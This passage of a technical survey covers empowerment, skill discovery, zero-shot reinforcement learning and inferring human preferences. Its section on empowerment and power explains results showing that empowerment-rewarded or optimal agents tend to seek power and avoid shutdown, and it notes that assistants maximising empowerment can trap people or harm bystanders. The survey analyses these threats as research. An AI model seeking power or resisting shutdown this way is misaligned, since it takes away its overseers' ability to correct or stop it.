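Closed-loop options bring a measurement problem of their own. In the second version of VIC, an option is simply the path the agent takes. The reward adds up how much easier each action is to guess once the final state is known:

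r = Σ [ln q(action | path so far, final state) − ln p(action | path so far)]

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, shows that this reward omits part of the mutual information between the path and the final state. The path also contains the environment's responses, which can reveal as much about the final state as the actions do. The missing part is

Σ [ln p(next state | path so far, action, final state) − ln p(next state | path so far, action)]

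If the environment is deterministic, both probabilities are 1 and the reward omits nothing. But suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the episode ends there. Given that the agent finished in A, the move to A had a probability of 1 instead of ½, so the reward is too low by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. These shortfalls add up along a path, which discourages the agent from heading for distant states that it needs luck to reach.

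Kwon fixes this by learning both probabilities and adding the missing term. The original and corrected versions all reached the maximum on grids without randomness, but the original fell short on grids with randomness. On a 15-by-15 grid with 35 rooms, the original failed to reach the far rooms, while a corrected version reached every room. When Kwon added a reward of 100 for one special room, the corrected agent, unlike the original, learned the best strategy, which was to aim for that room as long as it was still reachable and otherwise enter the nearest one.

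But the corrected reward also counts variation that is due to chance. A path determines its own final state, so the mutual information between the two is the entropy of the final states, regardless of what caused them to vary. In the example with A and B, an agent with only that one action would score 0.69 nats for a coin toss it can't influence. VIC's original reward gives it 0, which is also the capacity of the channel from its actions to the outcome. The corrected reward is therefore a worse measure of control, though it is better at getting an agent to reach varied states in a random world.

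### From empowerment to power

An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks power almost by definition, if power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. It has reason to collect tools and to avoid being switched off, because its empowerment would then be 0 bits. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that an ideal reward-maximising agent also ends up maximising empowerment.

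They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The variational lower bound on Self-AIXI's empowerment equals the empowerment itself minus the divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour.
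2. As Self-AIXI learns, its predicted behaviour approaches the optimal policy, so the divergence shrinks to zero.
3. The lower bound therefore rises to its maximum.
4. States with high empowerment offer many options, and having many options is a form of power.
5. An agent that learns to maximise reward therefore also seeks power, and not only because power helps it get reward.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the third step, because the bound can rise as the estimate becomes more accurate, without the agent moving. If the largest reward lies in a dead end, a perfectly trained agent goes there, and then both the divergence and the empowerment are zero. The first step is also doubtful, because it equates the probability of the actions given their outcome with the optimal policy. *Active Inference* suggests the opposite effect, that an agent's empowerment shrinks once it chooses actions to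 optimise an objective, because it has fewer ways of acting left.

Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments and assumed unlimited computing power. But their example of two regions with equal short-term reward, one of which offers more control, shows how an explicit empowerment bonus could lead an agent to choose the region where it has more power.

For ordinary reward maximisers, the theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provide a firmer argument. They define the power of a state by averaging over many possible reward functions R:

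POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return the agent could get from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward of the state it is already in, and the factor in front converts the return to a per-step average. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. A state from which the agent can choose between two such states has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

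The main proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right offers a choice of two. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Of the six orders, two put the 3 on the left and four put it on the right. For every order in which left is better, swapping two rewards gives a different order in which right is better, so going right is optimal at least as often. Shutdown is usually a single final state, while staying on leaves several possibilities. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

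This result counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify. Their theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, and learned policies are rarely optimal. Moving to the state with more power can also be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. In one of their examples, moving to a state with a power of ¾ is optimal for a third of reward functions, while moving to a state with a power of ⅔ is optimal for the rest.

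Power is useful to a reward maximiser only as a means of getting reward, so the agent may give up power to reach a state with few further options if the reward there is high enough. An agent rewarded only for empowerment is rewarded for control itself, and it has no task whose completion would give it a reason to stop.

### Short horizons and worthless outcomes

How much power such an agent would seek depends partly on T, the number of steps in the empowerment calculation. An agent that looks five steps ahead has no reason to begin a plan whose benefits come only after fifty, unless it also maximises the sum of its future empowerment, which Mohamed and Rezende suggest as an improvement.

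A short horizon may therefore make the agent safer, but Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. Suppose a hub connects to four rooms, and each room leads only back to the hub. An agent that starts in the hub can be in any of the four rooms after an odd number of moves, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number, it is always back in the hub and its empowerment is 0, so empowerment keeps alternating between the two values as the horizon grows.

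The formula also leaves out everything that happens before the final state. Turner and colleagues describe two environments with the same empowerment at every horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. Measuring the information in whole trajectories might fix this. In continuous spaces, the result also depends on how finely one divides the states, a choice that *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls the resolution convention.

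Empowerment ignores the value of outcomes, even with a better horizon or resolution. Eight switches connected to nothing have 256 settings, so an agent with time to set them all has 8 bits of empowerment. An agent choosing among 100 useful tools has only 6.6 bits.

### Empowering a person instead

An assistant could maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose this in *AvE* as a way to help people without inferring their goals. For instance, a robot can clear heavy objects blocking a hallway without knowing where the person wants to go. The method adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward.

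The researchers tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The table compares this assistant with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. Each cell gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, followed by the average number of steps in successful trials.

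| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

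Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the person stayed stuck. The empowerment assistant always freed the person, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

Calculating empowerment takes too long for training with real people, so in their user study Du and colleagues used the variance of the end states instead. Participants had to land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to keep it stable, and the participants succeeded more often.

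*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a contrastive method to extend the idea to more complex environments. The method measures "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's current action and a state some random number of steps later. This depends on what the person actually does, not on the best possible way of choosing actions, so the assistant can estimate it from observed behaviour. The method outperformed earlier ones on harder versions of the block grid and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

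Myers and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is hard to accept, since people usually care about only a few features of the world.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how that indifference can mislead an assistant. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. The assistant can either make the goals reachable, or block them and activate a board of seven useless switches. With the board, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals,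 the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which gives log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore activates the board, and the person can't reach any of their goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also apply this criticism to Myers and colleagues' method, but effective empowerment should avoid this particular mistake. People pursuing the four goals would keep trying the blocked moves and ignore the switches, so their actions would have no measurable effect.

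However, effective empowerment can't detect when an interface has been rewired to deliver the wrong goal. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals, and an interface delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. A rewired version delivers the other goal 90% of the time. In both cases the outcome gives about 0.53 bits of information about what the person wanted, but with the second interface the person gets it only 10% of the time. The same swap would be harmless if the interface took skill codes as input instead of a person's goals.

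Heitzig and Potham (2026), whose work Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on, instead score a state by the person's chances of achieving each of a set of candidate goals. Both the useless switches and the rewired interface score low. But the assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue them, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the assistant could manipulate the choice of goals.

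They also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In only 57.8% of them, the state with the highest empowerment was also the state where outcomes revealed the most about the person's goal. This was a favourable test, because every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was rewired.

An assistant that maximises one person's empowerment can reduce another's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which such an assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the environments tested.

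## How well unlabelled skills cover tasks chosen later

Like empowerment, skill discovery ignores which outcomes people want, but it usually prepares the agent for a task reward that arrives later. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that skills that maximise mutual information can miss most of the policies a later task might require. It also shows that, under strong assumptions about how the agent learns, the average of these skills is the best starting point for learning an unknown task.

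### Policies as points in a polytope

The analysis describes each policy by its state distribution ρ(s), which contrastive reinforcement learning also uses. Here the distribution covers the whole episode, including the starting state. A policy's average reward under this distribution is its return multiplied by 1 − γ, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest return.

Suppose three rooms are connected by one-way doors from A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts in a random room, and at each step it can stay or go through the door. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same room, so two choices in each of three rooms give 2³ = 8 such policies. With γ = 0.9, they divide the agent's time among the rooms as follows.

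| Policy | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 90.3% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Settle in B | 6.3% | 90.3% | 3.3% |
| Settle in C | 3.3% | 6.3% | 90.3% |
| Avoid A | 3.3% | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| Avoid B | 33.3% | 3.3% | 63.3% |
| Avoid C | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Always stay | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always move on | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

An agent that avoids C stays put in A or B and leaves C at once.

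The agent can also toss a coin at the start of each episode to choose between, say, settling in A and settling in B. Its state distribution is then halfway between the distributions of those two policies. A single policy that acts randomly within each room can produce the same distribution without the coin. The achievable distributions therefore include every mixture of the eight policies' distributions, and they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. In the ring it is a hexagon. The six settling and avoiding policies produce the distributions at its corners, and the last two policies both produce the one at its centre.

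Mixing two policies mixes their average rewards, so a mixture never beats the better of the two. Every point in the polytope is a mixture of corners, so for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal.

Each corner is also the best policy for some reward. Suppose C is dangerous, and the reward per step is 1 in A, 0.5 in B and −10 in C. Avoiding C is then the best policy, with an average reward of 0.47.

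Rewards that depend on actions as well as states require a larger polytope, which describes how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of this polytope are exactly the deterministic policies. In the ring, all eight deterministic policies would be corners. For example, a reward for standing still makes "always stay" the only optimal policy.

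### Which corners the skills occupy

The mutual information between skill and state is the average divergence of each skill's state distribution from the overall average:

I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s))

A skill that isn't at a corner is a mixture of corners. Replacing it with those corners, in the same proportions, leaves the overall average unchanged but makes the states more informative about the skill. The optimum therefore uses only corners, so each skill is the best policy for some reward.

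All the skills also have to be equally far from the average. If one were further away, using it more often would raise the mutual information. In the ring, using the three settling policies equally often gives an average of a third of the time in each room. Each settling policy is 0.72 nats from that average. The avoiding policies are only 0.33 nats from it, so the optimum leaves them out.

This equal distance limits the number of skills. With three states, there are three unknowns: the common distance and two numbers that fix the average distribution, since its shares add up to 1. Each skill adds one equation, so three skills determine all the unknowns, and a fourth would satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that there are at most as many distinct skills as states, unless extra corners happen to lie at exactly the same distance. There can be fewer,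 as in one of their three-state examples, which has only two. Once the agent reaches the limit, giving it more codes, or continuous ones, only produces duplicate skills.

The number of corners can grow much faster, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, there can be 1,024 corners but at most 10 skills. An agent that just picks its best skill for a new task will therefore often earn less than the best possible reward. In the ring with the dangerous room, its best skill is to settle in A, which earns 0.29 instead of 0.47 because the way from B to A leads through C.

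The counts don't measure how much reward the agent loses, since a missed corner may be close to one it has. The limit probably doesn't matter directly for a robot with a camera, which has far more possible states than a method like DIAYN has codes. The exponential gap is the more serious problem, because no practical number of codes could cover the corners.

Two obvious fixes don't close this gap. Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit to the number of states times the number of actions, but in an example with three states and six corners, this still found only three corners. Another fix is to train one policy for each state-action pair, rewarding only that pair. In a different three-state example, none of the resulting policies was optimal for a reward that applied equally in two of the states.

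### The best place to start learning

The positive result concerns the average of the skills. Imagine that the agent begins with a state distribution ρ, an adversary chooses a reward, and the agent adapts to a new distribution ρ*. Its cost is

[best achievable average reward − average reward of ρ*] + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The bracket is the regret, meaning the reward the agent still misses after adapting, and the divergence is the penalty for changing its behaviour. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the worst-case sum of the two is lowest when the starting distribution is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. That worst-case sum then equals the mutual information.

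The proof first finds the agent's best adaptation to a reward r(s). Ignoring the limits of the environment, the agent multiplies its starting distribution ρ(s) by e^r(s) and rescales the result to sum to 1. If the adversary wants to move the agent to an achievable distribution ρ⁺, the worst reward it can choose is ln ρ⁺(s) − ln ρ(s), up to a constant, which turns ρ into ρ⁺. The regret is then zero and the adaptation penalty is KL(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The adversary will choose the ρ⁺ with the largest penalty, so the best starting distribution is the one whose furthest corner of the achievable set, measured by this divergence, is as near as possible. A classic result in information theory shows that maximising mutual information solves the same problem.

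In the ring, the ideal start divides the agent's time evenly between the rooms, and its worst-case penalty is 0.72 nats. An agent that starts by settling in A could incur a penalty of 2.79 nats if the task requires settling in B.

The adaptation step is highly idealised because it changes the state distribution directly, without collecting data or working out which policy parameters produce the change. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm. In the ring, for example, "always stay" has the ideal starting distribution for adaptation because the agent starts in a random room, but a real learner that began with this policy would get no experience of the doors.

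The analysis also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that each skill has its own policy parameters. Practical methods use one network for all skills, and that network may be unable to represent some policies. This could leave holes in the polytope or split it into separate pieces, and it is unknown how that would affect the results.

*SEMDICE* (2025) adapts the regret objective to justify training an agent to maximise the entropy of the states it visits instead. In the ring, this gives the same even division of time. But dividing time evenly is not always the best preparation by the original measure. If the agent always starts in A, it can still divide its time evenly, but its worst-case score is then 1.10 nats, compared with 0.78 for the average of the best skills (lower is better).

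### Starting from the nearest skill

Agents usually start a new task from one of their skills, not from the average. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, therefore measure the divergence between the optimal policy for a task and the nearest skill. Every corner in the ring is within 0.28 nats of a settling skill, but up to 0.99 nats from the average. The agent still has to find out which skill is nearest, for instance by trying them all.

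Maximising mutual information doesn't guarantee a good set of skills by this standard either. When several sets tie for the maximum, some may contain two nearly identical skills. Yang and colleagues suggest checking how recognisable the least recognisable skill is, and prove that making it more recognisable can lower the worst-case cost under certain conditions. This doesn't help with corners that are too close to the average, like the avoiding policies in the ring.

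To reach those corners, they replace the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which METRA also uses. Their first objective, WSEP, adds up the distances between all pairs of skills. In an example with five corners, it can find all five, while maximizing mutual information finds three, but in other cases it returns duplicates. The second method, PWSEP, learns skills one at a time and places each as far as possible from every mixture of the earlier ones. The furthest point is always a corner, and any missing corner lies outside the existing mixtures, so the method eventually finds them all.

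PWSEP solves a problem for which Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no tractable algorithm, but it needs one round of training per corner, which could mean 1,024 rounds with only 10 states and 2 actions. The guarantee assumes that each round finds the true maximum. As with METRA, a designer also has to choose how to measure the distance between states.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) uses only a sample of the corners. It draws random rewards (500 in one experiment), finds the policy that maximises each one, and calculates the mutual information available from the resulting set. This gives a lower bound on empowerment that improves as the sample grows. The sample is likely to miss a corner that is optimal for only a narrow range of rewards, even though a user might want that policy.

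### Answering a reward without a list of skills

A set of skills can be useful for any task because it contains an optimal policy for every reward, or because it makes adapting easy even in the worst case. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) uses a looser standard: the agent should solve each new task in far fewer steps than it practised for. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is stricter. It evaluates the agent as soon as practice ends, with no further training, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

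*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) points out that one could, in principle, prepare for tasks chosen later by simply listing every reward to some level of precision and learning a policy for each. A practical method has to exploit what the policies have in common.

*Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) does this by describing the whole polytope instead of listing its corners. With 10 states and 2 actions, a policy's visits to the 20 state–action pairs must satisfy 10 equations, one per state, that balance the visits into and out of it. For a fixed starting distribution, this leaves 10 free numbers. Every achievable distribution, including the corners (up to 1,024), is a setting of those 10 numbers. Given a reward, the agent looks for the setting that gives the highest average reward without making any visit frequency negative. In large environments,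 a neural network has to learn this description from data, so the description is only approximate.

Forward-backward (FB) representations build on a ratio that contrastive reinforcement learning also uses: the probability of reaching a state after a given action, divided by that state's average probability. FB approximates the ratio with a dot product, F(s, a, z)·B(s′). Averaging the ratio times the reward over stored states gives the value of an action, so

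Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z, where z is the average of B(s′)r(s′)

The agent can estimate z from a few states with known rewards, then follow the policy it has already learned for that z. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), forward-backward (FB) policies trained on large and varied datasets reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods trained on each task.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs, which is 20 in the small example and infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. A large error may not be serious, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 multiplies the error too. The agent's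 behaviour suffers only if the error changes which action looks best.

FB is also hard to train because its representation and policies depend on each other. It failed to converge in 100,000 training steps even on a problem with three states and three actions. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by learning the representation for one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and improving on that policy once for each task. This simpler version converged on that problem and scored about 1.4 times as high as FB on average in larger tests. On a simulated quadruped, it scored 645, against 246 for FB. On a block-moving task, it scored 3, while a method that learns distances between states scored 30. The simpler version can't find the best policy for tasks that need more than one improvement.

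The available data and features limit these methods too. Jajoo, Sikchi and Agarwal (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, note that zero-shot policies are near-optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. Their method, which learns features by predicting what happens next and keeps them from becoming too similar, succeeded with narrow datasets on which earlier methods did badly.

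### Doing well on average

In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) defines usefulness as average performance over an assumed distribution of tasks. One such distribution is white noise, where each state's reward is random and independent of the others. VISR, an existing skill-discovery method that trains its features to maximise mutual information, comes close to optimising this average. Maximising mutual information therefore has some justification in the average case as well as the worst case.

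The policies are still at corners. A short code has to group many rewards together, and the best policy for a group is the optimal policy for its average reward. This can make the agent's behaviour narrow. Suppose the code contains only one number, the agent can reach and stay in any state, and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. With white-noise rewards, the best strategy is then to compare the rewards at just two states, go to the better one and stay there. Ollivier suggests practising on a mixture of task distributions, such as white noise and single goals, but it is unclear how much this would help.

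Some tasks have no solution at a corner. One example is using both actions equally often in a world with one state and two actions. Any ordinary reward either favours one action or rewards both equally, so an agent that learns only deterministic policies may never learn to choose between them at random. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, add a bonus for random actions to FB, so that it also learns policies between the corners. They prove that, with perfect training, one of these policies comes arbitrarily close to the optimum for any smooth objective based on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The agent still has to search for that policy when it receives the task.

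An agent with a good collection of policies still has to pick the right one for the task. Most zero-shot methods choose z by fitting the known rewards as closely as possible with least squares. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the closest fit doesn't always lead to the best available policy, and proposes adjusting z afterwards. Fitting z also requires a set of states labelled with rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) observes that if the reward comes directly from a user's reactions, the agent has to try things out to discover what the user rewards. It proposes exploring with the learned policies, balancing those that have earned reward so far against those that might reveal more about the task.

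## What an unlabelled reward leaves unspecified

However well an agent prepares for later tasks, someone still has to specify them. A reward built only from the states the agent visits can't give it any idea of what the people around it want, even if it explores thoroughly.

### Two households with the same data

Suppose two households buy the same robot and have identical kitchens. One household wants its cups upright on the shelf. The other makes mosaics and wants them smashed. Nobody is home while the robots train, and both run the same program with the same sensors. Every action has the same chance of every result in both kitchens, so the robots draw their experience D from the same probability distribution. With W for the household's wish,

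P(D | W = upright) = P(D | W = smashed)

By Bayes' rule, if the two wishes were equally likely before training, they are still equally likely after it, whatever the robot has seen. The mutual information between W and D is therefore zero. The robot computes its reward from D, perhaps using some random numbers, so the reward can't contain any information about W that D lacks.

This applies to rewards based on similarity to a remembered goal, the odds that a state follows an action, how recognisable skills are, the distance between skills, novelty, or the robot's empowerment. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because both robots get better at the same things.

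Suppose the robot has two equally common DIAYN skills, one that places the cup upright and one that smashes it. The outcomes are easy to distinguish in camera images, so each skill earns a reward of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Smashing earns more than placing if the robot drops and breaks the cup in one of every ten attempts to place it. Given an image of broken pieces, the best discriminator then assigns the smashing skill a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, so smashing earns 0.60 nats. Placing earns 0.69 nats when it succeeds and −1.70 when it fails, for an average of 0.45.

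Other unlabelled rewards may favour keeping the cup whole. Empowerment probably would, since the robot can still move, fill or smash a whole cup. But each of these rewards favours the same outcome in both kitchens, so it matches a household's preference only by luck. Each skill that maximises mutual information is the best policy for some reward, but that doesn't solve the problem, because smashing the cup is the best policy for the mosaic maker's reward.

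The argument assumes that the household's wishes haven't affected what the robot observes, and that nobody considered those wishes when designing or instructing it. In practice, at least one of these assumptions is usually false.

### What a goal image leaves open

The simplest way to give the two robots different tasks is to show each one a picture of what its owners want. The households would choose different pictures, and a goal-conditioned policy can accept either. A person then supplies the information about the task, but a picture contains less of it than one might think.

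Suppose a photo of a cup on a shelf shows ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the cup is upright, whether its handle points right and whether the blind is down. The photo shows the value of all ten, but not which ones the owner cares about. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of features that might matter, so identifying the right one would take another ten yes-or-no answers. Several photos would narrow the possibilities, since a feature that varies among them probably doesn't matter.

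The photo also leaves out anything the camera can't see, such as whether the cup is clean inside. It doesn't specify how the robot should reach the goal either. Because DISCERN's reward depends only on the final image, a robot that knocks over a vase outside the picture on its way to the shelf gets the same reward as one that doesn't.

DISCERN's learned similarity gives most weight to the features that the agent can reliably reproduce. That probably suits a Seaquest player, who cares about the submarine and not the fish. But in the cart-pole test by Warde-Farley and colleagues, the agent neglected the pole, which it would have to balance in the usual task.

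If a kitchen robot can get a cup onto the shelf but the cup lands upright or on its side at random, the cup's orientation doesn't help the discriminator identify the goal. Training then gives orientation little weight, and a cup on its side earns nearly the full reward. The handle's direction might affect the reward a lot if the robot can easily control it, even though nobody cares which way the handle points.

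### Wishes recorded in a room

A kitchen where people live contains clues to what they want, even if nobody takes a photo. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

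This evidence can be strong. Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. She picks a route at random if she doesn't care about the vase, and always takes the clear one if she does. After one trip, the vase is twice as likely to be intact if she cares as if she doesn't. After ten trips, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. But if the vase is in a corner that none of her routes cross, it stays intact either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

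Shah and colleagues' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), generalises this reasoning. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features,

r(s) = θ·f(s)

where f lists features such as the number of broken vases and θ gives their weights. It also assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps and picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the return she can expect from that action. She therefore usually chooses good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of the room's present state s₀ is a sum over everything she might have done:

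p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past that ends in s₀ | θ)

RLSP searches for the weights θ that maximize this probability. At each update, it computes how to change θ to make each possible past more likely, then averages these changes, weighted by each past's probability given s₀. The robot adds the inferred reward to the one it was given.

The researchers tested RLSP in small gridworlds against three robots. One followed only its stated reward, one was also penalized for any change to the room's features, and one was also penalized for making states unreachable.

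| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for unreachable states | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a toy train running, as told | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
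| Keep it running without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the apple test, RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted more. In the train tests, one battery was missing and the train was running. RLSP correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked having batteries, since either preference would explain the missing battery. It failed the last test because Alice would never have gone near the vase. It passed when the researchers treated her starting point as unknown, because some of her possible routes then crossed the vase.

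RLSP needs an exact model of how the environment responds to actions, and people have to write the features and choose T. If T is too small, RLSP assumes Alice has had little time to reveal her wishes. If it is too large, RLSP still infers what to avoid but can miss what she wants done. For example, picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she has little interest in apples. Shah and colleagues also note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

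*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the present state as an implicit choice from all the states the environment could have been in. Inferring preferences from the state this way only works if people had a real choice. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A robot could easily conclude that he likes it messy.

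Lindner and colleagues extended RLSP to simulated robots. Their version, Deep RLSP, learns features with an autoencoder and trains networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. It compares the features of this simulated past with those of the behaviour its current reward would produce, and increases the weights of features that are more common in the simulated past.

Given a single state from a half cheetah that had learned to run backwards, Deep RLSP trained an agent that earned an average return of 5,730, compared with 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler reward, for having features similar to those of the observed state, did better, at 12,443. Using this reward is close to treating the state as a goal image. Deep RLSP did better at balancing a pendulum, where it scored 303 out of 1,000 and the simpler reward scored 6. It also came fairly close to copying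 a half cheetah that balanced on its front leg, which the simpler reward failed to do.

All these states came from agents that had successfully learned a particular behaviour, so they are much easier to interpret than a real person's kitchen. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) tested several systems on arrangements of household objects by 72 people. Each system had to place further objects where the same person had put them. The best one used the objects already in place and that person's earlier arrangements, and got 59% right. Some human raters also found it unclear what the person wanted.

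The best system relied on GPT-4, and the best one without a language model got only 37% right. Much of the top system's performance therefore seems to come from what language models learned from human writing about where things usually go.

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that agents trained among people pick up information about those people's preferences, which can help a separate preference predictor learn from less data. The predictor still needs some data on what people want.

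### Why behaviour doesn't determine a reward

Even complete knowledge of how people behave would not be enough to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, and turns the reward into a policy:

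p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward R. For any reward, some planner produces π, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Suppose a household always puts its cups on the shelf. The natural explanation is that it wants them there and is competent. Another is that it wants them smashed but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. To make this precise, define the opposite planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

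(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so watching the household for longer or in other kitchens can't decide between them.

We can't rule out the strange explanation by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The opposite explanation is about as simple as the natural one, since it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, because they don't need to describe the person's biases. For example, the person might have no wishes and happen to follow π, or might want to do exactly what π does at every moment. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so these results assume a reasonable one.

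This uncertainty can lead to many mistakes. Suppose a robot handles ten cups, and the household wants either all of them whole or all of them smashed. If the robot keeps k cups whole, it makes 10 − k mistakes in the first case and k in the second. One of these numbers is at least five, so no policy can guarantee fewer than five mistakes, half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result, in which the loss is half the largest possible regret.

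They connect the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. They call these assumptions normative because they can't be learned from observation. One example is RLSP's assumption that Alice tends to choose actions with high returns. If Alice had the opposite wishes and tended to choose actions with low returns, she would leave the room in exactly the same state. RLSP excludes this possibility only because its designers built in the assumption that she doesn't behave this way.

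It may still be possible to infer preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share many of the necessary assumptions. It seems safe to assume that people mostly keep their cups where they want them, but less safe to assume that Bob's room is the way he wants it.

### Where the benchmark scores came from

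Some of DIAYN's hopper skills hopped and some of its half cheetah skills ran forwards, even though its unlabelled reward specified neither task. These behaviours emerged partly because people's choices made them more likely.

The designer must choose which information about the state the discriminator receives. Eysenbach and colleagues show how to steer DIAYN by replacing q(z | s) with q(z | f(s)), where f is any function of the state. For the ant's waypoint task, f returned only the ant's centre of mass. An ant that changes its pose without moving its centre of mass then earns nothing, but one whose position identifies its skill can earn the full reward.

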